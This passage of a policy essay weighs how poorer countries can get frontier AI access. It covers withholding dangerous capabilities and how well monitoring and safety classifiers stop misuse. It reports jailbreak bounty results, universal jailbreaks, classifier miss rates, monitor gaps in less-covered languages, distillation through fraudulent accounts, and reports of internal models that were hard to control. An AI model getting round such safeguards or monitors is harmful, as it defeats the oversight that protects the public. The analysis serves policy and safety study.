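Open-weight models also depend on companies choosing to release them. The World Bank notes that firms tend to publish a proprietary technology when they expect to earn more in neighbouring markets than they lose by giving it away, and they may stop when that changes. The Brookings essay uses "open access" for both APIs and downloadable weights, and its warning about dependence on developers applies to both. But once a company has published a model's weights, it loses most of its power over those who have them, and copying them costs almost nothing. Vaccines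 and satellites didn't work this way, so Wiaterek and Snoeij's precedents fit API access better than open weights.

Better terms for recipient countries could also weaken the provider's control. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India might use its large market to demand both frontier models and the means to develop its own. Other countries have different things to bargain with. The Democratic Republic of Congo mined 52% of the world's tantalum in 2025, a metal used in the capacitors inside advanced chips, but it may not be able to withhold tantalum without hurting itself more than its customers.

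### Three routes to national capacity

Adapting a foreign open-weight model is the cheapest route, because its developer has already paid for the training. Upeo Labs, a Kenyan start-up, does this with Meta's Llama models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that organisations without specialised chips can download smaller models that run on ordinary servers. Software tools now let an agronomist with no coding skills build an advice service for local farmers.

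The cost rises steeply with model size. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the file takes up 1.4 terabytes, which requires eighteen 80-gigabyte graphics processors (GPUs) just to hold it in memory. The Brookings essay cites a survey of data scientists on Zindi, an African platform, in which only 1% had GPUs on their premises. Another 4% paid for GPUs in the cloud, and most of those could afford no more than $1,000 a month. The remaining 95% used ordinary laptops or free online tools. Sub-Saharan African countries also average 87 blackouts a year, compared with one in North America.

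The cost of training a national model depends mostly on how capable it has to be. InkubaLM needed far less data and computing power than large companies' models. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) examines whether Brazil and Mexico could train larger models that would be useful but well short of the frontier. It proposes training for longer so that a country can manage without immediate access to the newest chips.

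India is attempting a bigger scheme, in which the government pays for access to about 18,000 GPUs that private companies own and operate. Start-ups and researchers get subsidies of up to 40%, and start-ups building foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others build applications on, pay nothing. In return, the government takes a stake of roughly 2–4% in the firms it helps. Sarvam AI, an Indian company, already publishes open models. Sharma and Munga doubt that most smaller countries could copy the scheme, because India has a large budget, many engineers and more bargaining power with suppliers. Brazil's government owns its main research supercomputer, Santos Dumont, outright, so it also pays for maintenance and upgrades, and it still buys the chips from NVIDIA.

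Almost no country can afford to match the frontier. The Brookings essay cites a forecast that the largest training runs could cost more than $1 billion each by 2027, and Woodward and Rogoyski say costs are growing by a factor of two to three and a half each year. Five American technology companies plan to spend more than $750 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure. That is more than Argentina's annual economic output. A country that caught up would have to spend much more the next year to stay there.

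Countries can also pool their resources. More than thirty institutions in Latin America and the Caribbean contribute to Latam-GPT, a language model coordinated by Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence. They have assembled over eight terabytes of text, including material in Quechua and Mapudungun, under agreements that let each institution keep ownership of its data. South Africa's public supercomputing centre serves researchers from neighbouring countries that could not maintain one themselves.

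Pooling splits the cost of data and machines, but partners have to agree on who pays, who gets to use the machines and who fixes them. Sharma and Munga report that an earlier Indian project linking African hospitals and universities with Indian ones suffered delays and confusion over responsibilities. They also consider it an open question how well regional models will perform and whether anyone can sustain them commercially.

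### Adoption before industrial policy

Some development economists think most governments should spend their money on adopting AI rather than building it. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, published by the Center for Global Development, argues that high public debt leaves little room for expensive AI industrial policies, and that governments often measure the full cost of these policies poorly. Grigorian thinks they can afford to help businesses use existing AI productively, by improving governance and the business environment. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, likewise expects the gains to come from "adoption and diffusion", and Policy Magazine's *AI and the Global Majority* reports his view that it would be futile for poorer countries to race to build the biggest model.

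*Sovereign AI* (2025), a paper written with developing economies such as India in mind, models sovereignty as a weighted sum of several kinds of capacity, including control over models and the embedding of local languages and values. For each kind, a parameter represents how much capacity a dollar buys, which depends on a country's institutions, suppliers and ability to carry out projects. Where those are weak, a government that buys GPUs gets little capacity for its money. About half of sub-Saharan Africa's population had electricity in 2022, and those without it would benefit more from getting it than from a national language model.

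This is a strong objection to national training programmes, at least outside a few large economies. It is much weaker against adapting open models, which can cost a government very little and which the World Bank recommends as the step after adoption. It also does not answer the argument from permission, because each ministry that adopts a foreign API has more to lose if the service stops.

Governments can reduce that risk fairly cheaply while they adopt AI. The World Bank advises them to make national systems work with several platforms and providers. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access and also develop the ability to run models domestically, using open-weight models as a hedge and sharing capacity regionally. For example, a health ministry could use an American API for difficult cases and keep an open-weight model on a local server for routine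 questions. If it lost access to the API, patients could still get answers from the local model, though the service would be worse.

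## The case for withholding the most dangerous capabilities

Supporters of monitored access and of open weights disagree about who should hold a model, but both want people everywhere to be able to use the strongest ones. Some AI companies, security officials and researchers think a few capabilities are too dangerous to offer widely even under monitoring, mostly finding unknown software flaws, breaking encryption and engineering pathogens. If only these were withheld, a pharmacist in Nairobi could still ask about drug interactions.

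Supporters of withholding the most dangerous capabilities argue that safeguards sometimes fail, and that one failure may be enough to cause serious harm. They also argue that customers can use an API to copy what a model can do, and that defenders need time to prepare before attackers get the same tools.

### When one failure is enough

When Shevlane described structured access, he was thinking mostly of spam and disinformation. Stopping 99.9% of attempts is excellent for a spam filter but may be poor protection against an engineered pandemic. Suppose 3,000 people seriously try to get a model's help with a pathogen, and the safeguards have a 99.9% chance of stopping each of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. Most people who got such help would still fail, because they would also need materials, equipment and skill.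 But even if only one in a hundred of them caused an outbreak, the overall chance of an outbreak would be about 3%, which is high for something that could kill millions.

These figures are illustrative, and real attempts are not independent, because someone who finds a jailbreak can share it and the provider can notice and fix it. Still, monitoring will generally do more to prevent harms that require many successful attempts, such as fraud, than harms that require only one.

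Providers also have trouble enforcing limits on access and use. On the day Anthropic announced that only about 50 organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview, a small group in a private online forum also gained access, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Two months later, PBS reported, Amazon's chief executive warned the White House that researchers had bypassed the guardrails of another Anthropic model, Fable 5. A provider that can't fully control access for 50 customers will struggle more with millions. But Anthropic was already withholding Mythos when the forum users gained access, so withholding can fail too.

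Withholding a capability also prevents customers from copying it into another model by distillation. The original provider can't monitor the copy. Leicht's *Cut Off*, an essay on why access to frontier AI will become scarce, cites reports that developers six to nine months behind the frontier owe part of their success to distillation. A provider that answers dangerous questions for vetted customers has to trust them not to train another model on the answers.

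### Time for defenders

Mythos Preview can help attackers and defenders alike. In tests it found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, across every major operating system and web browser. The Next Web reported that it was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. If Anthropic had sold it to everyone at once, attackers could have exploited a flaw as soon as they found it, while defenders would still have had to write a fix, test it and get people to install it. Anthropic instead shared a version with Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and other selected companies so that they could improve their security first, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026).

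A head start like this also protects people who never get access. A clinic in Nairobi that runs Windows is safer once Microsoft has fixed a flaw and the clinic has installed the update. But the head start doesn't protect software that a Kenyan company wrote for the clinic unless someone gives the company access to the model or checks its code.

In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than a hundred other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported. The signatories also wrote that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Delaying access therefore also weakens security, since a hospital outside the first group to receive it has to prepare without the best tools.

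How long a head start should last depends on the danger. Leicht thinks defenders might deal with software flaws quickly and take "another few weeks" over biological risks. The biological estimate seems optimistic, because no country can build vaccine factories or train nurses in a few weeks. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that defences can catch up at all in some fields, because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. If they are right, a provider that waited for adequate defences might wait forever. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk, want to go much further than restricting access and have governments build the means to halt frontier AI development worldwide.

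### The countries most exposed to misuse

Poorer countries have their own reasons to want dangerous capabilities kept scarce. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) argues that the harms of very advanced AI would fall disproportionately on countries with weak state institutions and recurring armed conflict. Africa alone had more than 50 conflicts between non-state groups in 2017, and AI could make such conflicts more frequent and destructive. The paper also cites Myanmar, where the share of people online rose from under 1% in 2011 to about 44% in 2020. People gained information and work, but others used the new platforms to spread hate speech that worsened ethnic violence.

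Weak institutions matter most after an attack. A power company with plenty of engineers might restart a damaged grid within hours, while one with few could take weeks. A disease spreads further where clinics are scarce and sanitation is poor. If insurgents use an AI model to mass-produce propaganda in local languages, a new government may know nobody at the company that made the model. Poorer countries can cheaply copy some defences, such as a software patch or a security rule, but not a health system. So if an AI company judged a release safe because American hospitals and utilities could cope, it would be ignoring the places least able to cope.

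This exposure argument gives poor countries a reason to support restrictions they didn't write, but it does not show that their citizens should be the ones denied access. Cyberattacks and pathogens cross borders. Denying a model to everyone in the Democratic Republic of Congo would not stop a criminal in Europe from attacking a Congolese bank, and it might deprive the bank of a defence. If exposure is the concern, the sensible policy is to keep the capability from likely attackers everywhere and to help defenders in the most exposed countries early.

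Abungu and colleagues also discuss dangers other than misuse. One is that rich countries capture most of the productivity gains from AI and companies bring home work they had sent abroad. Excluding poorer countries from the best models could widen the economic gap between them and rich countries. Abungu and colleagues recommend that everyone who cares about people in these poorer countries try to influence how companies develop AI, which is closer to Wagner's demand at the Security Council than to a policy of withholding.

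### Why a US government would limit access abroad

Leicht expects the US government to limit foreign access, though he does not welcome this. The government's likely motives include preventing misuse and theft. Intelligence agencies might also want to learn which software flaws a new model can find and exploit them before anyone fixes them. Chips are scarce, so serving foreign customers can leave less computing power for American ones. Once the government controls access, it could also use that control in disputes over trade or other matters.

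The argument over Mythos showed two of these motives. In late April 2026, Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more organisations access to the model, for a total of roughly 120. The White House objected partly on security grounds, as the Wall Street Journal first reported. It also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many customers without slowing the government's own use. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects sensitive US government systems, was among the users. A shortage of computing power is a real constraint, but it has nothing to do with whether the 70 organisations could be trusted.

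On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set out a procedure for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives the full text. The procedure has three steps:

1. The NSA's director decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using a classified test of its cyber abilities.
2. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
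3. The developer and the government work together to choose the trusted partners who get early access.

Participation is voluntary, and by its own terms this part of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing. An earlier draft set the period at up to 90 days, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that an early, unsigned draft would have made the process mandatory.

The 30-day limit applies only to the government's head start, and the order does not limit how long trusted partners may have a model before everyone else gets it. The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous solely because it could help design a pathogen would not be covered. Under a separate provision, officials are to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The exposure argument supports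 this kind of help, but the provision is for American institutions. The order does not bar foreign partners or promise them anything.

The government has since gone further than the order's voluntary terms suggest. The export order against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 followed ten days later, and critics said it amounted to a licensing system, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models and that the NSA examines unreleased ones more thoroughly than the public knows. A foreign government therefore can't rely on the published procedure to predict when it will get a model.

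### Secret findings in cryptography

The most drastic recent restriction concerns mathematical findings. In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers used Mythos Preview to improve attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. They published both results, and neither affected systems in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought it was an almost ideal time to find out which schemes were weak, because the world was already replacing its older encryption with post-quantum schemes, which use different mathematics to withstand quantum computers.

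The companies handled their next findings differently. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the official US post-quantum standards.

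It is less clear whether the government also tried to stop the research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause it and to confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. VandeHei also reported a request to pause, made partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work, but he could not establish whether all the companies complied. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency disputes these accounts. The companies did not announce a pause in their statement.

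Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, thinks a pause would be a mistake (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous discoveries carefully and give others time to prepare, but she objects to slowing the research itself. People trust an encryption scheme because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser has a commercial interest because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but Green has made a similar case for public research.

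Her distinction between publishing a discovery and looking for one is sound, and the companies appealed to it in their statement. It is harder to maintain when an AI model is doing the research. Both companies are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Those safeguards may block a mathematician in Lagos who has a legitimate reason to test a cipher, while the companies' own researchers can keep testing what unreleased models can do. Limiting dangerous answers can therefore also limit who is able to do the research.

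The arrangement is fairly good for ordinary users in poorer countries. The companies kept the attack secret, but a bank in Nairobi can adopt the same post-quantum standards as a bank in New York if it has the money and engineers. Foreign governments have more reason to be uneasy, because the companies reported the weaknesses to a government whose agencies break other countries' codes, and those countries may still depend on the weak encryption.

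### Models that stay inside the company

Companies could withhold whole models as well as particular capabilities. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) is based on conversations with more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be safely released, because the models had been difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some people wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

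The main worry behind withholding these capabilities is that the model itself will misbehave, which checking customers' identities would do little to prevent. The worry would apply as much to a trusted American hospital as to a stranger abroad. An API that offered only older models would still be useful, but it would not provide the promised access to the frontier.

Keeping a model internal doesn't remove the danger either. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills this, and said the company is also responsible for how it uses models itself. Unreleased models were behind some of the worst recent incidents, including a July hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Internal use also concentrates power in the companies, because their staff could do research and write software with tools that no outsider has.

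Mills describes a middle option in which companies keep the model to themselves but sell products that use it for particular kinds of work, such as science or mathematics. Others could then benefit from a drug or a software fix without being able to ask the model anything they like. Poorer countries might gain a good deal from this, but the companies would choose which problems to work on and might neglect diseases that mainly affect people who can't pay.

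### Danger, nationality and delay

Restrictions based on a capability's danger are easier to defend than restrictions based on a user's nationality. In September OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but to limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A Kenyan security company could try to qualify by showing who it is and what it does. A rule that excludes all foreigners would give it no such chance and would still admit an American criminal.

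A customer's nationality can still affect the risk. An American court can punish a customer in Texas who copies a model, but it has little power over a company abroad whose own government wants the copy. That is a reason for stricter checks on customers in some countries, but a poor reason to treat Malawi like China. Outsiders will also find it hard to tell whether the US government is excluding them because of danger, a shortage of chips or a trade dispute, since the test used to designate models under the June order is classified.

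A temporary delay is easier to accept than permanent exclusion, but repeated delays can have much the same effect. Leicht expects each new model to go first to the US security agencies, then to trusted defenders and vetted companies, and to reach everyone else a few months later. By then the next model would already be going through the same stages, so everyone else would always be a few months behind. The lag would matter little to a clinic using AI to diagnose malaria, because an older model still works, but it could matter a great deal to a bank defending itself against criminals with newer tools.

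Withholding will probably delay the spread of most capabilities rather than prevent it, because other researchers will make the same discoveries. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developing about half of these innovations took the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end chips, too little computing power to detect reliably, although proving an idea at full scale often takes far more.

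Poorer countries may sometimes want companies to wait longer before publishing attacks on encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own vulnerable encryption in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. A health ministry with two overworked engineers is unlikely to match that. If the companies published the attacks as soon as their own systems were safe, the ministry would have equal access to the findings but would still be using the encryption that the attacks break.

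## Whether monitoring stops misuse

The case for withholding dangerous capabilities starts from the claim that safeguards sometimes fail. A provider can block a dangerous answer before the user sees it, or detect misuse later and close the account. It may also deter people who expect to be identified. Blocking has become much harder to defeat, at least for questions about biological weapons, but skilled testers have usually got through in the end. Detection has caught criminals and spies, some only after they had done harm. There is hardly any public evidence on deterrence.

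### Blocking dangerous answers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe one of the largest published tests of safety classifiers. The researchers, who worked at Anthropic, began with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which subjects are allowed. In chemistry, for example, the model may list common medicines but may not help purify restricted chemicals. A language model used the rules to write many examples of harmless and harmful exchanges, and the researchers trained two classifiers on them. One checks questions, and the other checks answers and can stop the model partway through writing. When a new danger appears, the company can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

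The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a field. They consider universal jailbreaks the main danger because a novice trying to make a weapon needs reliable help with many steps and can't tell which answers are wrong. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody had got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give, though some had extracted harmful information.

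The prototype also refused too many harmless questions to be practical, so the researchers built a more lenient version and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. The results are in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary with the same title as the paper. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The strict prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attack, but the low refusal rate was measured on the lenient version.

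A public demonstration in February 2025 went less well. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four people had done so by the end, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic says the demonstration was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to test the instructions in a laboratory. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in practice it could fix weaknesses as they appeared. These are fair points about a lone amateur, but a government weapons programme could have its own chemists judge the answers.

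*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs less computation and examines each answer together with the question that produced it. A quick check of the model's internal activity covers all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a second, more accurate classifier. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the system flagged only 0.05% of requests. Paid testers spent about 1,736 hours on some 198,000 attempts to get past it. They found one serious weakness, which let them get answers to most of the eight target questions, but no universal jailbreak.

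Finding one weakness in 198,000 attempts is not enough to show how much safer the new system is. When Cunningham and colleagues tested the older design, testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about four, with roughly a one-in-nine chance of finding one or none. The bounty programme also missed a universal jailbreak for an intermediate version of the system, which experts outside the programme later found with a lot of effort and automated tools.

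Even a successful jailbreak may make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues examined two jailbreaks that cut a model's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. Because the loss varied so much, they expect attackers to find methods that reduce performance less.

### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model, using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second took more than seven hours and required a new method. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

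The number of hours experts need to break a model's safeguards is an imperfect measure of how safe the model is. When the institute tested OpenAI's safeguards, the company let the testers see its monitors' reasoning and switch off some protections to examine the others separately. An outside attacker would have neither advantage, and the company might close the attacker's account partway through. But a determined group could spend seven months trying instead of seven hours.

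The protection that monitored access provides can also vary widely between companies, and between kinds of misuse at the same company. In a talk summarised in *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute estimated that getting past safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. More capable models are not automatically better protected. Across the models in one competition, the institute found that differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack. The amount of work the company had put into its defences mattered most.

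Newer models do better on some tests. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2%. It also refused more harmless requests, 4.7% compared with 1%. Four private companies looked for jailbreaks that would unlock forbidden abilities without making the model much worse, and found none. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with software exploits, and the company added defences against them.

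OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) argues that one safeguard failure is not enough for a serious cyberattack, because an attack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model and the attacker has to get past the safeguards repeatedly. Suppose each dangerous request has a one-in-five chance of getting through, close to the rate at which OpenAI's monitors missed cyber examples in a deliberately hard test. If the attempts were independent, the chance of getting twenty through in a row would be about one in 95 trillion. They are not independent for an attacker with a universal jailbreak, which works on the twentieth request as well as on the first. OpenAI's argument is therefore much weaker against that attacker than against one who has to find a new trick at every step, which is why companies and governments put so much effort into looking for universal jailbreaks.

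### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic took a more cautious approach with Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company's classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the "safety margin". If a classifier blocked only dangerous requests, a small misjudgement could let one through. Anthropic made the margin wider than for any earlier model, so a jailbreak that fools the classifier slightly should unlock only harmless work.

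For cybersecurity, Anthropic divides requests into four groups. It prohibits things like ransomware. It also blocks "high-risk dual use", such as writing code to exploit a flaw, which both professional security testers and criminals do. It blocks much of the "low-risk dual use" group, which includes finding flaws that other models can already find. The last group is ordinary work such as debugging, which its classifiers should allow but sometimes block.

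Amazon's researchers reported a bypass that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. The bypass led to the model's withdrawal in June. Anthropic says what the model did was routine defensive work inside the safety margin. Every other model the company tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

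That figure covers one technique that the company already knew about, and the company measured it on its own classifier. It doesn't measure what share of unknown techniques would fail. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Legitimate users lost more access in biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology questions diverted to a less capable one. It considered this better than delaying Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. In August it retrained the classifier with more detailed rules, which cut diverted biology requests by about 85% in its tests. Patients could then ask Fable 5 about their lab results, and students could ask about cells. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design were still diverted, so a vaccine researcher in Nairobi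 could not use Fable 5 for professional work.

Tech Jack Solutions cites early Anthropic data showing that Fable 5 switched to another model in fewer than 5% of sessions. That could still be far more than the 0.05% of requests that the classifiers flagged in December 2025, though a session can include many requests and Fable 5's classifiers cover more subjects. Neither average is a good guide to how often classifiers affect people who work in restricted fields, such as virologists, who may trigger a biology classifier every day.

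### How serious a jailbreak is

People also disagree about what counts as defeating a safeguard, so they can agree about what a model did and still disagree about whether its protection failed. Soon after Fable 5's release, the hacker Pliny the Liberator claimed in posts to have got around its restrictions. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic denied the posts showed a jailbreak of its safeguards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) took the opposite view. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that thousands of hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak, but that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrower ones.

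Anthropic has proposed a scale for cyber jailbreaks that would make such disputes easier to settle. It scores each jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | What gets a low score | What gets a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Other available tools can do the same thing | The output speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on one flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
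| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that gives no capability gain gets 0 regardless of its other scores. Reviewers can raise the calculated level if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

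Because capability gain depends on what else is available, the same jailbreak can become less serious over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before anyone else would have been serious then, but would score 0 today because every scanner detects it.

This is a sensible way to decide whether one company's mistake calls for an emergency response. It works less well as a standard for the whole industry, because each company can excuse a weakness by pointing to other models with the same ability. The draft also covers only cyber risks. Anthropic is writing it with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all three of which have a commercial interest in keeping models on sale. A country that depends on these models would have reason to want a say in how the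 scale is used, since a high score could persuade a government to cut off access.

### Catching misuse afterwards

A provider that fails to block a request can still act against the account later. OpenAI calls this "a coarse tool", because defenders and attackers often make similar requests. A business whose app serves many people can attach an identifier to each user's requests. If one patient misuses a Kenyan clinic's app, OpenAI can then act against that patient without cutting off the clinic's access.

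Companies' threat reports show that monitoring detects misuse, though often late. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health-care and emergency services, and had threatened to publish it unless they paid ransoms, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Anthropic closed the accounts when it discovered the operation, but the criminal already had the data. In November 2025, it reported a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent about ten days tracing the operation and closing accounts, but the spies had already broken into a few of their targets.

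In both cases, monitoring let the company stop further use of its model and warn people, but the reports can't show how much misuse monitoring missed. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks since February 2024. That would be an excellent record if there were 45 such networks in total, but a very poor one if there were 4,000. An increase in the number of users caught could also reflect either better detection or more misuse.

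OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's monitors caught 94.8% of dangerous biological examples and 80.6% of dangerous cyber examples in deliberately difficult test sets. The company built these sets from borderline real conversations, its investigators' cases and synthetic examples. The results show only how well the monitors recognise kinds of misuse that the company has already thought of.

A provider could estimate how many malicious accounts it misses by running two separate detection methods on the same accounts. Suppose one finds 40 malicious accounts, the other finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The second method found 30% of the first method's accounts. If it finds the same share of all malicious accounts, there are about 100, and the two methods have missed 42. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way. For malicious accounts the estimate is probably too low, because someone skilled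 enough to hide from one method is more likely to hide from the other too.

Distillation is a different kind of misuse, because each request can be harmless and only the overall pattern reveals the misuse. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers. Anthropic said it discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running.

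It would be difficult to stop this copying with the quota that Shevlane suggested. The February figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary customer could reach in a few months. A quota low enough to stop the copying would also stop many legitimate users, unless the provider could tell that thousands of accounts belonged to the same customer. Closing the accounts doesn't undo the copying, because the companies keep the answers they have already collected.

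### One hundred accounts in ten million

Serious attackers are probably a tiny share of users, so even very accurate monitoring would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of a provider's 10 million accounts belong to people planning serious harm. Monitoring that flags 95% of those accounts and only 0.1% of the innocent ones would flag 95 malicious accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones.

| | Accounts | Share flagged | Number flagged |
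|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 95% | 95 |
| Innocent | 9,999,900 | 0.1% | about 10,000 |

About one flagged account in 106 is malicious, so a provider that automatically closed every flagged account would cut off more than a hundred innocent customers for each attacker.

The provider could have staff review flagged accounts before closing them. At fifteen minutes each, that would take about 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. If staff correctly identified 90% of the attackers they reviewed and mistook 1% of the innocent users for attackers, the provider would close about 86 malicious accounts and 100 innocent ones, and 14 attackers would keep their access. That is much better than automatic closure, and a large company could afford it, but 14 attackers would be far too many if they were trying to make a pathogen.

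False alarms also add up over time. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05% per request, someone who sends a thousand harmless requests has about a 39% chance of having at least one blocked, if the errors are independent. In practice, the errors concentrate on people who ask about sensitive subjects, so a pharmacist in Nairobi who asks about toxic doses all day will probably be blocked much more often than a novelist.

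### Languages the monitors know less well

Suppose one million of the ten million accounts use Swahili, and the false-alarm rate in Swahili is twice as high, at 0.2%. Monitoring would flag about 2,000 innocent Swahili speakers instead of 1,000. Swahili speakers would be 10% of the customers but 18% of the innocent people flagged. If malicious users are equally common in every language, only about one flagged Swahili account in 210 would be malicious. Staff would need to review twice as many Swahili cases to catch the same number of attackers, and the provider might have few reviewers who read Swahili.

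Only a better classifier would lower the Swahili false-alarm rate without letting more attackers through. Sharma and colleagues translated some of their training examples into other languages, which should help, but a translated question may not use the words a Kenyan farmer or chemist would choose.

Monitoring that covers some languages poorly can miss misuse as well as block harmless users. The UK AI Security Institute notes that a model can understand languages that the smaller model monitoring it does not, which may make a more capable system easier to attack. The UN scientific panel's finding that models can be less safe in many languages supports this concern. If monitoring is weaker in one language, attackers anywhere have a reason to use that language, so the gap is also a security problem for people who don't speak it.

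An overall average can hide such gaps almost completely. Suppose a language accounts for 1% of requests and has a false-alarm rate of 1%, twenty times the 0.05% in the December 2025 trial. Those false alarms would add only 0.01 percentage points to the overall rate. A government negotiating access for its citizens should therefore ask how often the monitors raise false alarms and how often they miss real misuse in its own languages. The provider would need speakers of those languages to write realistic test questions.

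### Identity checks and deterrence

Closing an account does little to deter someone who can open another. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts in the distillation case suggest that determined groups can do this on a large scale. Identity checks should make a ban harder to escape, and they give the police a name to investigate. But someone planning a crime may use a stolen identity or live in a country whose courts won't cooperate. Providers also can't easily measure how many crimes monitoring deters, and some of the people it deters may move to an unmonitored model.

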